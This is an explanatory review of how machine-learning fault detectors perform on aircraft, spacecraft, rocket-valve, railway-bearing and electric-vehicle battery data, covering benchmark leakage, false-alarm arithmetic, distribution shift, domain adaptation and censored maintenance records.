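An airline could not expect the same precision in service, because warning flights make up almost a fifth of *Pneuma*'s data and would probably be much rarer in a whole fleet. For the A320 duct leak, VSFormer's precision of 65.5% corresponds to false alarms on about 1% of normal flights. If only 100 of 10,000 flights were warning flights, the model would find ten of them and raise about 103 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 9%. The fleet would also include the flights that the benchmark leaves out, in which early wear may make the correct answer unclear.

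*Pneuma* also has a form of the leakage found in the bearing studies. According to its appendix, the researchers put the flights linked to each fault in time order, then split them 7:2:1 into training, validation and test sets. This prevents a classifier from training on later flights in the same sequence, but it still trains on the earlier flights before a fault and is tested on the last flights before the same fault. It may therefore learn the peculiarities of that aircraft, or of the weather in those weeks, as well as signs of the fault. The test flights are also the closest to the failure, when those signs should be strongest.

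The published scores don't show how much this helps the classifiers. A fairer test would keep all flights before a given fault in the same set, and ideally all flights by a given aircraft. Until someone runs such a test, 60.2% is better read as an optimistic estimate of how well the best classifier would rank flights before a new fault.

The score also cannot be converted into a miss rate for faults, because it counts flights. Suppose a test set contains ten faults, each preceded by 100 warning flights, and a model finds 100 of the 1,000 flights. If it found ten flights before each fault, it missed no faults. If it found all 100 flights before one fault and none before the other nine, it missed 90% of the faults. Recall per flight is 10% in both cases, and the score would be the same if the number of false alarms were also the same.

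To estimate the miss rate, researchers would have to count the faults for which the model raised an alert early enough for the airline to act. They would also need to report its false alarms per thousand normal flights. *Pneuma*'s 13,310 warning flights represent roughly 130 faults if every 100-flight window is complete. If a monitor found all of them in a fair test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 2.3%. The 777 test has only 800 warning flights, which may come from as few as eight faults. If the monitor found all eight, the upper bound would be about 31%.

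Such a result would still apply only to bleed-air faults. *Pneuma* says that unexpected system faults usually lead to unscheduled maintenance, disrupted flights and aircraft out of service. An airline might reasonably accept missing a few per cent of such faults, but the same miss rate would be far too high for a gear whose failure destroys a helicopter.

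## How well do they find faults in spacecraft, trains and road vehicles?

The harm that a missed fault or a false alarm can do depends partly on the vehicle. An airliner lands within hours, and a technician can then inspect it. Nobody can do that with a spacecraft, so its own software has to respond to a fault. A train can stop within minutes, but only if a detector beside the track measures the affected wheel in time. An electric car has no technician on board and spends most of its life parked.

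### How a spacecraft handles its own faults

*On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) describes the conventional design for handling spacecraft faults as a combination of preset limits, confirmation times and operator supervision. A confirmation time is how long a reading must stay beyond its limit before the software reacts.

According to *Space AI* (2025), the software usually isolates the suspect component first, then switches the spacecraft to a known safe configuration and keeps essential functions running until ground staff can check what happened.

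That configuration is often a safe mode. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, define this as a state in which non-essential equipment is off and the spacecraft points in a direction that gives it enough power, a stable temperature and contact with operators. Safe mode protects against many kinds of fault, so the software can trigger it without diagnosing the fault.

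Interplanetary spacecraft often enter safe mode. Pujari and colleagues used a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 of these spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post about the study behind that database, gives a 60% chance that a spacecraft will enter safe mode within 200 days.

A false trigger mainly causes delay, because the spacecraft stops its normal work until the next scheduled contact and then waits while engineers investigate, prepare a correction and transmit it. The delay matters most for spacecraft with electric engines, which push so weakly that they may have to run continuously for weeks or months. Pujari and colleagues warn that interruptions can lengthen such a mission and use up its safety margins.

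Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* that a missed fault can lead to the loss of the spacecraft. It therefore makes sense to trigger safe mode readily for most of a mission. By contrast, shutting down an aircraft engine unnecessarily in flight is itself dangerous.

During a landing or an engine burn that puts a probe into orbit, a false detection can do as much damage as a missed fault, because the spacecraft cannot pause and try again later. *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, makes an exception for such critical events to its rule that fault protection should put the spacecraft in a safe state. NASA attributes the loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999 to landing software that shut down the engine too early because of spurious sensor signals.

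Engineers have tried using machine learning to handle faults in orbit on a small scale. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026), a review of monitoring for very small satellites, describes a system that kept learning in space and reached a balanced accuracy of 89%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faults detected and the share of healthy cases that raise no alarm. A system that detected 78% of faults and never raised a false alarm would score 89%, and so would one that detected every fault but raised an alarm in 22% of healthy cases. If alarms automatically put the spacecraft into safe mode, the second system would leave it hardly ever able to do its work.

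*Space AI* says that engineers can explore learned recovery strategies in simulation, but that using them in operation requires verification, a safe fallback and clear limits on what the software may do by itself.

### The trouble with the older NASA data

Operators on the ground also look for faults in telemetry, the stream of readings that a spacecraft sends home. Their software raises an alarm when a reading leaves its limits, but they usually find subtler problems by hand. Researchers hope learned models can take over part of this search, and for years tested them mainly on two NASA datasets. One came from SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture, and the other from the Mars rover Curiosity. *A Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Spacecraft Anomaly Detection* (2024) counts 82 channels and 105 labelled anomalies across the two datasets.

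Some of the labels look wrong. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020), by Wu and Keogh, shows three stretches of data from one rover channel in which the reading freezes in almost the same way. The dataset labels only one of them as an anomaly, so if a detector found all three, two would count as false alarms. Wu and Keogh accept that the dataset's creators may have had other evidence for the labels, but doubt it.

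Many of the anomalies are also too easy and too common. *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) found that simple methods outperformed the leading deep-learning models on both datasets, in which anomalies make up more than 10% of the test readings. *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (2024) reports a recent consensus among researchers against using the two datasets to compare methods. High scores on them are therefore poor evidence that a detector would work on a real mission.

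### The European Space Agency's benchmark

*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) was meant to replace those datasets. Spacecraft engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled real telemetry from three missions, but the benchmark uses only two because the third mission's anomalies were few and trivial. The names of the missions and channels are hidden.

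| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of record | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Channels (monitored for anomalies) | 76 (58) | 100 (47) |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |
| Share of readings labelled | 1.80% | 0.58% |

A rare nominal event is an unusual but planned change, such as a manoeuvre or a calibration. A spacecraft reset is a rare nominal event if operators commanded it and an anomaly if they did not, even though the readings may look the same. None of the methods that Kotowski and colleagues tested could explicitly tell the two apart, so the study's main results count both as events to detect. Recall in these results is therefore the share of unusual events found, which may differ a great deal from the share of faults found.

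The main measure is the F0.5 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The F0.5 score gives more weight to precision than to recall, because investigating false alarms takes up engineers' time. A detector with perfect precision that misses 60% of events scores 0.77, while one that finds every event but has a precision of 40% scores 0.45. That preference may suit a tool that helps operators while onboard limit checks still protect the spacecraft, but the score would be a poor way to choose a detector to replace those checks.

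A detection counts as correct if it overlaps a real event. A detector could therefore score well by raising very long alarms, so Kotowski and colleagues lower its precision score according to how much normal data it flags. The table shows the method with the best F0.5 score in each test.

| Test | Best method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Telemanom, pruned | 99.9% | 42.4% | 0.786 |
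| Mission 1, all channels | Telemanom, pruned | 5.0% | 87.0% | 0.061 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Windowed isolation forest | 95.1% | 94.0% | 0.949 |
| Mission 2, all channels | Five-standard-deviation rule | 20.3% | 97.2% | 0.241 |

Telemanom is a neural network that forecasts each reading and flags those that differ greatly from the forecast. Pruning removes its weaker detections. On all of Mission 1's channels, about 19 of every 20 of Telemanom's alarms were false, even with pruning. On all of Mission 2's channels, no learned model did as well as a simple rule based on how far a reading lies from its average.

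A spacecraft can have thousands of channels, and each additional channel a detector monitors increases the chance of a false alarm. If each channel had a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, independently of the others, six channels would produce at least one false alarm on 6% of days and 58 channels on 44%.

The high scores for Mission 2's 11 channels are weak evidence that the methods can find faults, because most of the events were planned changes that caused sudden jumps in the readings. When Kotowski and colleagues counted only anomalies, no method could accurately distinguish nine real anomalies from the planned events. Even finding all nine would establish, with 95% confidence, only that a method misses fewer than 28% of such anomalies.

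### Later results on the ESA data

Scores have improved considerably since 2024. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that needs no labelled faults. Each month the system trains on the previous month's data and looks for anomalies in the new month's, so it could start work in the second month of a mission. It uses an autoencoder for Mission 1 because the readings are fairly stable. Mission 2 switches between distinct operating states, so the system groups similar readings and flags those far from any group.

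The system sets its alarm threshold by fitting a curve to the highest 2% of recent anomaly scores and estimating the score that only 1% would exceed. The threshold can change by at most 5% a month.

| | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1 | 85.2% | 40.8% | 0.700 | 2.3% |
| Mission 2 | 72.1% | 62.1% | 0.698 | 19.9% |

These F0.5 scores are much better than the 0.061 and 0.241 from 2024, although the tests divided the data differently. The system still missed 59% of Mission 1's events. On Mission 2 it flagged a fifth of all normal readings, and alarms that cover so much of the record will overlap some events by chance. Alcarria and colleagues also chose the two designs after studying the complete record of both missions, which would be impossible in a mission's second month. They suggest starting with a generic detector and choosing the design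 later, but generic detectors did poorly in their preliminary tests.

With monthly retraining, the system could also learn to treat a slowly developing fault as normal, because it discards only extreme readings before training and would keep a small, steady drift.

Models that learn from labelled events can do better when given enough channels. Nguyen and colleagues tested a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each related channel. With all of Mission 1's channels, it had a precision of 83% and a recall of 63%. With six channels, its precision was about the same, but its recall was 1%.

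Those figures may be unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues define accuracy so that it can never exceed recall, yet they report 98% accuracy for the model with 63% recall. They may have counted individual readings instead of whole events for this model. They also report identical results for another network on Mission 1 and Mission 2, which suggests a copying error.

The highest scores come from a public competition on Mission 1's data. Allegrini and Pompei (2026), in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry*, combined models of single channels to decide whether the spacecraft as a whole was behaving abnormally. Competitors could see their scores on 35% of the test data during the contest, and on the other 65% only after it ended. The entry came first on the 35% with a score of 0.931 and third on the 65% with 0.853.

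Part of that drop probably comes from choosing the version that scored best on the visible data. Allegrini and Pompei compared several versions, and the best on the visible data was not the best on the hidden data. One version scored 0.856 on the visible data and 0.900 on the hidden data. An operator who tries many monitors on the same few faults and keeps the one that scores best should expect a similar drop on new faults.

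A detector could score 0.853 and still miss many events. With perfect precision, it would need a recall of only 54%. The competition also treated planned events and anomalies alike, so the score does not show how many faults the entry found.

### A rocket engine's valves

A monitor on a launcher has far less time to work than one on a satellite. Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues developed a monitor for the electric motors that open and close a rocket engine's valves (*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, 2025). European launchers currently rely on analysis after the flight, but reusable ones will also need monitoring during it.

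The data came from a simulation of one valve. Each run recorded 14 channels, such as current, speed and position, 1,000 times a second. Basora and colleagues simulated nine types of fault, each with a different property of the motor or valve out of range, and a tenth with all nine properties out of range. Only three types could be separated from the rest of the data (abnormal inertia, abnormal load, and all nine properties out of range), so the team built and tested the monitor on those.

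An autoencoder trained on healthy runs compresses a tenth of a second of data, and a classifier then estimates the probability of a fault. The system raises an alarm when a running total reaches a set level. The total grows by the amount that the probability exceeds a limit, shrinks when the probability is below it, and never falls below zero. A brief false reading hardly changes the total, but with a limit of 0.75 and a steady probability of 0.95, the total grows by 0.2 every hundredth of a second and reaches the alarm level of 4 after a fifth of a second.

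| | Development test | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty trajectories missed | 31% | 34% |
| Healthy trajectories with a false alarm | 3% | 6% |

Most of the faults the monitor missed seem to involve abnormal inertia, which looks much like normal running. The monitor found the great majority of the other two types of fault, usually in about 0.2 seconds. When it found abnormal inertia on the longest valve movements of the development test, it took 29 seconds on average, which may be too late for an engine that burns for a few minutes.

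The miss rate also leaves out the seven types of fault that Basora and colleagues set aside, so it covers only faults that the model can separate. If all ten types were equally common and the monitor missed every fault of those seven types, its overall miss rate would be about 80%.

The doubling of the false-alarm rate is uncertain, because the 3% is based on only two false alarms. The mix of valve movements is a more likely cause of the increase than the one Basora and colleagues suggest, a fall in the proportion of faulty data from 75% to about 15%. In the final test, 17 of the 19 false alarms came from the longest type of movement, which gives the running total more time to build up. The fall in faulty data alone should not affect the false-alarm rate, which is calculated only from healthy runs.

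Raising the limit from 0.75 to 0.92 cut the false alarms in the two tests from 21 to 1, but the miss rate rose from about 30% to 40%. Neither setting would be good enough for automatic action. If one run in 1,000 had a fault, a monitor with the final test's error rates would raise about 90 false alarms for each fault it found. Each false alarm could shut down a healthy engine during a launch. Basora and colleagues call the work a first step and plan to test the method on real motors.

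### Following a bearing from one detector to the next

The bearing that failed at East Palestine warmed by 36°C between two trackside detectors without reaching the alarm limit at the second.

To catch such a rise, software first has to match readings of the same bearing from different detectors, for example by identifying each car and counting its axles. It can then compare the bearing's latest reading with its earlier ones and with those of the other bearings on the train. If hot weather has warmed every bearing by 10°C, comparing them with each other removes most of that effect. A learned model can also predict a bearing's normal temperature from the train's speed, load and recent braking. The alarm then depends on the gap between the predicted and measured temperatures.

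An invented example shows why a better prediction helps. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5°C. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7°C. A train of 100 four-axle cars has 800 bearings. If the errors follow a normal distribution, these would be the false alarms:

| Rise that triggers an alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|
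| 15°C | About 14 on every train |
| 30°C | About 1 in every 110 trains |

If a learned model halved the random error, the railroad could lower its alarm limit from 30°C to 15°C without more false alarms, and so catch bearings that warm more slowly. The bearing at East Palestine would have triggered an alarm at either limit.

Public trials that count how many failing bearings such a model misses are hard to find, and much of the research on trains uses other signals. Kreuzer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) recorded the sound of commuter trains in regular operation and trained a small neural network to recognize damaged bearings. In *Airborne Sound Analysis for the Detection of Bearing Faults in Railway Vehicles*, they report that it detected faults reliably, including kinds of damage that were not in the training data. This is encouraging because a damaged bearing can become noisy before it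 becomes hot. But measurements on commuter trains are weak evidence of how well the method would work on freight cars passing a detector in all weathers.

*Novel features for the detection of bearing faults in railway vehicles* (2023) used a test rig with a commuter train's motor and trained its model only on healthy bearings. *Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection* (2026) used continual learning to detect wheel faults, so that a trackside model could keep updating as trains passed.

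Railways also use learned models on track circuits, which detect trains by passing a current through the rails. *Track Component Failure Detection Using Data Analytics* (2025) explains that if any part of the circuit fails, the signalling system treats the track as occupied. Trains then stop, which is expensive but safe. A learned model can check the same electrical signals for early signs of failure. The model in *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) sorts these signs into ten types of failure.

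If this model misses a fault, the railway has a delay it might have avoided, but the track circuit still fails to its safe state. According to the study, the method does not interfere with the existing equipment. A hot bearing has no safe state, because it keeps carrying the weight of the car until somebody stops the train. The same miss rate could therefore be acceptable for the track circuit but not for the bearing.

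### Batteries in electric cars

The most dangerous battery faults in an electric car lead to thermal runaway, in which a cell produces heat faster than it can lose it and may set fire to neighbouring cells. One possible cause is an internal short circuit, a small leak of current inside a cell. Charging is a good time to look for a short circuit, because the car is standing still and the charger controls the current.

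Cells connected in series receive the same charging current, so the voltages of healthy cells should rise together. A cell with an internal short loses some of its charge, and its voltage lags. For example, a 100-ohm internal short in a 100 amp-hour cell at 3.7 volts leaks 0.037 amps. Over a day the cell loses about 0.9% of its charge, which might lower its voltage by 5 to 10 millivolts. A drop that small is hard to distinguish from measurement error and ordinary differences between cells. A 10-ohm short drains about 9% a day and is much easier to detect, but leaves less time to act.

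The car's electronics can hide an early sign of a faulty battery cell. They regularly even out the charge between cells, which removes some of the difference that a monitor is designed to detect. A monitor that also tracked how often each cell needs correction would provide better evidence.

Researchers have moved from laboratory battery cells to data from cars on the road. An early example is *Realistic fault detection of li-ion battery via dynamical deep learning* (Nature Communications, 2023). *SynForceNet* (2026) describes a later study of early warnings, which used 21,175 charging records from 10,154 vehicles at 30 public charging stations, and cites it as evidence that warnings are feasible even with very mixed data from real use.

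Despite its size, that fleet provides only about two charging records per vehicle, enough to compare one car with another but not to follow a battery as it deteriorates. Serious faults would also be scarce. If one car in 10,000 developed a dangerous fault in a year, a fleet of this size would be expected to contain about one. The same fleet would produce about 5,300 false alarms a year if each car charged once a week and the monitor raised a false alarm on 1% of charges.

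Data from real cars are also harder to interpret than laboratory data. *SynForceNet* notes that a monitor usually has only the few signals from the car's battery management system, that some readings are missing or noisy, and that vehicles and driving conditions vary. *Cross-modal topology decodes battery faults from sparse voltage snapshots* (2026) addresses part of this problem by looking for faults in occasional voltage readings, which would suit cars that do not send a continuous record.

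Chan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *VBFDD-Agent for Electric Vehicle Battery Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, turn battery signals into written descriptions that a language model can use to support maintenance. They argue that older methods, built for particular situations and fixed procedures, work less well in complex real use. A written explanation could help a mechanic decide what to check after an alert, but it would not help if a faulty battery never triggered one.

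## Why do models fail when conditions change?

Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in service, takes four forms.

New operating conditions change the readings without changing how the machine fails. In a hotter climate, for example, both healthy and faulty engines run hotter, so the model has to extrapolate. A different mix of movements probably explains why false alarms doubled in the final test of the rocket-valve monitor.

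The proportion of machines with faults can also change while the faults look the same. For example, a developer might train a monitor on equal numbers of healthy and damaged gearboxes, and an airline might then install it in a fleet where 1 in 100 is damaged.

When the link between signal and fault changes, the same reading no longer indicates the same condition. If technicians replace a vibration sensor with a less sensitive one, a reading that used to indicate slight damage may now indicate severe damage. Redesigning a bearing can have the same effect if the new design fails at a vibration level that the old one tolerated.

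Finally, a fault may be of a type missing from the training data. For example, a supplier might change a coating, and seals might then begin to fail in a way nobody has seen before.

### Correcting for a changed share of faults

Engineers can correct exactly for a changed share of faults. The calculation uses odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault given the readings are the odds before anyone looks at them, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the readings. A change in the share of faults affects only the starting odds, so:

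corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of a fault in service / odds of a fault in training)

Suppose half of the training examples came from faulty gearboxes, and the model gives a gearbox a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1 that it is faulty. The starting odds were 1 to 1 in training, but if 1% of gearboxes in service are faulty, the starting odds there are 1 to 99. The corrected odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%.

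| Model's score | True probability if 1% are faulty | True probability if 0.01% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% |

The correction requires that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data, and that healthy and faulty parts each produce the same readings in service as they did in training. The operator must also know the share of faults in service. It can estimate this share from the alarm rate:

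alarm rate = recall × share of faults + false-alarm rate × (1 − share of faults)

The share of gearboxes that are faulty can be estimated from how often a monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor detects 90% of faulty gearboxes, raises false alarms on 5% of healthy ones, and raises an alarm on 5.85% of all gearboxes, then 1% are faulty. But if hot weather has raised the false-alarm rate to 6% without anyone noticing, the monitor will raise an alarm on 6.84% of gearboxes. The same calculation, still assuming a 5% false-alarm rate, will then give an estimate of 2.2%, although the true share is still 1%.

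The correction does not work for the other three shifts because it multiplies every part's odds by the same number, so it can't change how the model ranks the parts. In desert heat, a healthy engine may score higher than a worn engine flying in cool air. A damaged gearbox with a new, less sensitive sensor may score lower than a healthy one with the old sensor. When a fault is new, the score measures only how closely the readings resemble those of old faults. If that score is already low, correcting for rare faults lowers it further.

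### Tests on new loads, bearings and aircraft

Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*, measured how new operating conditions affect fault detection in an electric motor. They trained autoencoders on healthy data, one version with every load and another with only loads of 0% and 25%, and tested whether the models could detect one broken rotor bar.

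The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random faulty recording gets a higher anomaly score than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The single-sensor columns show the best result from any one type of sensor. Jensen and colleagues designed the cross-sensor model to cope with shifts. It reconstructs each type of signal from the others, such as vibration from current and voltage.

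| Load in the test | Single sensor type, trained on all loads | Single sensor type, trained on 0% and 25% | Cross-sensor, trained on all loads | Cross-sensor, trained on 0% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| 75% | 0.980 | 0.428 | 0.947 | 0.870 |
| 100% | 0.684 | 0.235 | 0.730 | 0.605 |

At 75% load, the single-sensor model went from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. At full load, it gave the healthy recording a higher anomaly score than the faulty one in about three out of four pairs. The cross-sensor model's performance fell much less, probably because a heavier load changes current and vibration together. But both models did poorly at full load even when they had trained on it, so the change in load only partly explains their poor results there. The scores for training on all loads may also be too high, because Jensen and colleagues cut the healthy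 recordings into tenth-of-a-second pieces and divided them at random between training and testing.

A model can work well in each condition separately and still fail when a single threshold is used across all of them. On a second motor, the cross-sensor model's AUC was between 0.86 and 1.00 at each of 14 speeds, but 0.68 when Jensen and colleagues pooled the speeds. This can happen when data from healthy operation at one speed score higher than data from faulty operation at another.

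One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each operating condition, based on a running average of recent scores that look healthy. Even with these thresholds, the miss rate for one broken bar rose from 2.7% when the system was trained on all loads to 8.4% when it was trained on only the two lightest. The system missed none of the three other faults, which included three and four broken bars. The method assumes that the operating condition is known, so it does not handle unmeasured changes. It also assumes that the machine is still healthy just after a change.

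A new bearing can be as difficult for a model as a new load. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) had an AI agent rebuild three published methods for diagnosing faults in the Paderborn bearings. The original papers reported accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9%. When Chen and colleagues kept one bearing of each type out of training, the rebuilt methods reached 58% to 67%, and all three diagnosed the new inner-ring fault as an outer-ring fault. The researchers could not obtain the original division of the data, so their test may differ from the published ones. The test also used so few bearings that misdiagnosing one has a large effect on the score.

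Tests on real aircraft parts are rarer. In *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) used airline records of compressors that supply air to the cabin. Their main measure of health was the surge margin, which shows how close a compressor is to unstable airflow. Compressors in different positions on the aircraft start with different margins, so the same value can mean that a compressor is nearly new in one position but nearly worn out in another.

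In one study, researchers trained a model on two compressors from one aircraft, which had lasted about 6,300 and 6,900 flight hours, and tested it on three others.

| Test compressor | Total life | Average error | Average error after adjusting for expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different aircraft, same position | 6,600 hours | 128 hours | 245 hours |
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 hours | 1,530 hours | 1,222 hours |
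| Different aircraft and position | 11,300 hours | 1,952 hours | 1,149 hours |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the large errors mainly to the difference in lifespan. The model used flight hours to help estimate how far through its life a compressor was, on a scale suited to lives of about 6,600 hours. The adjustment estimates a new compressor's lifespan from how quickly its surge margin initially falls. When used with a different type of model, it reduced the largest error to 761 hours.

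All these errors would probably be larger in airline use. The model predicts the fraction of life remaining, and Zhang and colleagues converted that fraction to hours using each compressor's true lifespan, which nobody would know while it was still in service.

They then trained on 17 compressors and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for all 18. The adjustment, combined with the better model, reduced the average error from 1,276 hours to 412. But it increased the error for two compressors, from 734 hours to 877 and from 716 to 1,129. Their early readings showed almost no steady trend, so the estimates of their lifespans were unreliable.

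Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, tested how well a model predicts the remaining life of simulated jet engines with unfamiliar faults. Each set of engines had its own fault or combination of faults, and they left one set out of training at a time. The typical error was 10 to 13 flights for most sets, but 19.6 for engines in which only the fan wore out. The model usually overestimated the remaining life of those engines. Henry and colleagues suggest that the engine's controller hides fan wear at cruise by holding the fan speed steady, so the wear appears instead in temperatures and fuel flow, which other faults also affect. The error was larger for these engines even though some of the training engines had fan wear combined with other damage.

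### Domain adaptation

Engineers often have labelled data from one fleet and only unlabelled readings from another. Domain adaptation uses both to train a model for the second fleet. (The related field of domain generalization, Zou and colleagues explain, tries to prepare a model for new machines without any data from them.)

Wang, Ragab and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, describe a common design with three networks. An encoder converts the readings into features, and a predictor estimates remaining life from them. A third network tries to tell from the features which fleet an engine belongs to. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce

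error in predicted life on the labelled fleet − error in identifying the fleet

The encoder therefore learns features that help predict remaining life but look the same in both fleets. Other methods omit the third network and directly reduce a statistical distance between the two sets of features.

Wang and colleagues used simulated engines to compare eight adaptation methods with an unadapted model. Across 12 pairs of datasets, the unadapted model's average error was 36.4 flights. The best method reduced this to 21.9, while the worst increased it to 41.0. The gains were largest where the unadapted model did worst. In one such case, the best method cut the error from 60.8 flights to 22.5.

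Adaptation can also make results worse, which researchers call negative transfer. On one pair of datasets from a newer simulator, the unadapted model had an error of 9.4 flights, and all eight adaptation methods had larger errors, from 9.9 to 12.2. On another pair, from the older simulator, seven of the eight did worse than the unadapted model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the datasets were already similar, or that the methods matched noise in the new data.

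A more basic problem arises when the two fleets have different shares of worn engines. Suppose half of the labelled engines are worn, but only 5% of the new fleet is. If the encoder makes the two fleets' features indistinguishable, the predictor has to classify the same share of engines as worn in both. A predictor that is correct for the labelled engines will then classify half of the new fleet as worn, so at least 45% of the fleet will be healthy engines that trigger false alarms. If the shares are reversed, it will classify only 5% of the new fleet as worn and miss at least nine in ten worn engines.

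Wang and colleagues point out that data from a new fleet often come mostly from healthy engines, so unequal shares of healthy and worn engines are common. Some methods try to match healthy engines with healthy ones and worn with worn. Without labels, these methods must rely on the model's predictions of which engines are worn, and training on a wrong prediction can reinforce it.

Matching also assumes that a feature means the same thing in both fleets, which may be false after a redesign. *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis* (2025) found that making features look alike across all conditions was not enough to handle complex changes. Zou and colleagues report that recent methods have begun to keep some information about the particular machine and its conditions.

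An operator may be unable to tell whether adaptation has helped, because measuring the error requires labels from the new fleet. Wang and colleagues chose every method's settings using only labelled data from the original fleet, as an operator would have to. They could tell which results got worse only because the simulator supplied the true remaining lives.

Another option is to build a new model for each type of machine. Chen and colleagues gave AI agents two hours to do this on each of 24 public datasets, then tested the models on machines or operating conditions that the agents had not seen. On average, the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, removed 43% of a simple baseline's error, while two pretrained time-series models removed 11% to 12%. But nearly one in ten of GPT-6 Astra's models did worse than the baseline. When the agent had to choose a model's design before seeing any data, its score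 fell from 44% to about 30%. Being able to build models quickly therefore makes data from the type of machine being monitored more valuable, including records of how its parts fail.

### How maintenance removes the evidence

Successful maintenance reduces the number of recorded failures. If an airline removes a bearing because a monitor predicted a failure, nobody learns whether or when the bearing would have failed. Statisticians call such an incomplete history censored, and Henry and colleagues note that airline records consist largely of censored histories.

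Retraining a model on maintenance records affected by its own alarms can teach it the wrong thing. Suppose that before an airline had a monitor, 60 of every 100 bearings with high vibration failed within 50 hours. The airline now removes every such bearing as soon as the monitor raises an alarm, so none of them fail. If engineers label the removed bearings "no failure" and retrain the model, it will learn that high vibration is harmless. If they label every removal as a failure, the model will learn to predict its own earlier alarms.

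Statistical methods for censored data avoid both mistakes by recording only that the bearing lasted at least until its removal. But they need some similar bearings to have stayed in service longer, and a rule that removes every bearing above a threshold leaves none. No airline could deliberately leave suspect bearings in a helicopter gearbox to see how long they last. The failures that still occur are mostly ones the monitor missed. They are valuable for retraining, but there will be very few if the monitor is good.

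The compressor records have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues call them "run-to-failure" data, but all 18 histories end in a planned removal. If the airline changed its removal policy, the correct answers would change even if the compressors wore out exactly as before.

Workshop inspections can recover some of the missing information, because a technician who dismantles a removed bearing can see whether it was damaged. That finding can serve as a label for training a model to detect faults, but it doesn't show how much longer the bearing would have lasted. Running removed parts to failure on a test rig could show this, but the tests are expensive and their conditions differ from those in flight.

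About one reported fault in six ends as "no fault found" when the workshop examines the part, according to an estimate that Henry and colleagues cite from a 2018 paper on aircraft hydraulics. The alarm may have been false. But the fault may also appear only in flight, when the part is cold, vibrating or under load, or technicians may have removed the wrong part and left the faulty one on the aircraft.

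If engineers label a part healthy whenever the workshop finds nothing wrong, they put some real faults into the training data with the wrong label. Suppose a monitor reports 600 faults and the workshop finds nothing in 100 cases, but 40 of those parts have an intermittent fault. The monitor's recorded precision will be 83%, when the true figure is 90%. Retraining on these records will treat 40 faulty parts as healthy, and the model may stop reporting faults of that kind. It is safer to give cases where the workshop finds nothing their own label and check whether the same alarm returns after the repair.

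### What drift monitoring misses

Drift monitoring compares recent data with the training data and warns engineers when they differ. The simplest methods track the average and spread of each sensor's readings, while more elaborate ones compare whole distributions or test whether a classifier can distinguish new data from old. After a warning, engineers can investigate the cause, stop using the model on unfamiliar data, or retrain it, which may require a regulator's approval.

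Drift monitoring can work well for new operating conditions. If an airline moves its aircraft to a hotter region, air temperatures and engine readings change across the whole fleet, and a drift monitor should detect the change within days. It will also react to harmless changes such as the arrival of summer, so someone has to decide which warnings matter.

A single faulty engine hardly affects the data for the whole fleet. In a fleet of 400 engines, one that runs 20°C too hot raises the average by 0.05°C. If readings from healthy engines have a standard deviation of 10°C, the fleet average varies by about 0.5°C by chance, ten times the effect of the faulty engine. Comparing each engine with its own history is far more sensitive, but a fault can still go unnoticed if it keeps every reading within the engine's usual range.

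Faults that are hard to detect early seem to be common in real airliner data. In *Pneuma*, the early signs of a fault were often too faint for anomaly detectors to pick out. A drift monitor that looks for unusual inputs has the same difficulty, so it can report that the data look normal while the diagnostic model, which was not trained on the new fault, also reports nothing. The two systems seem to confirm each other, but both rely on the same uninformative readings.

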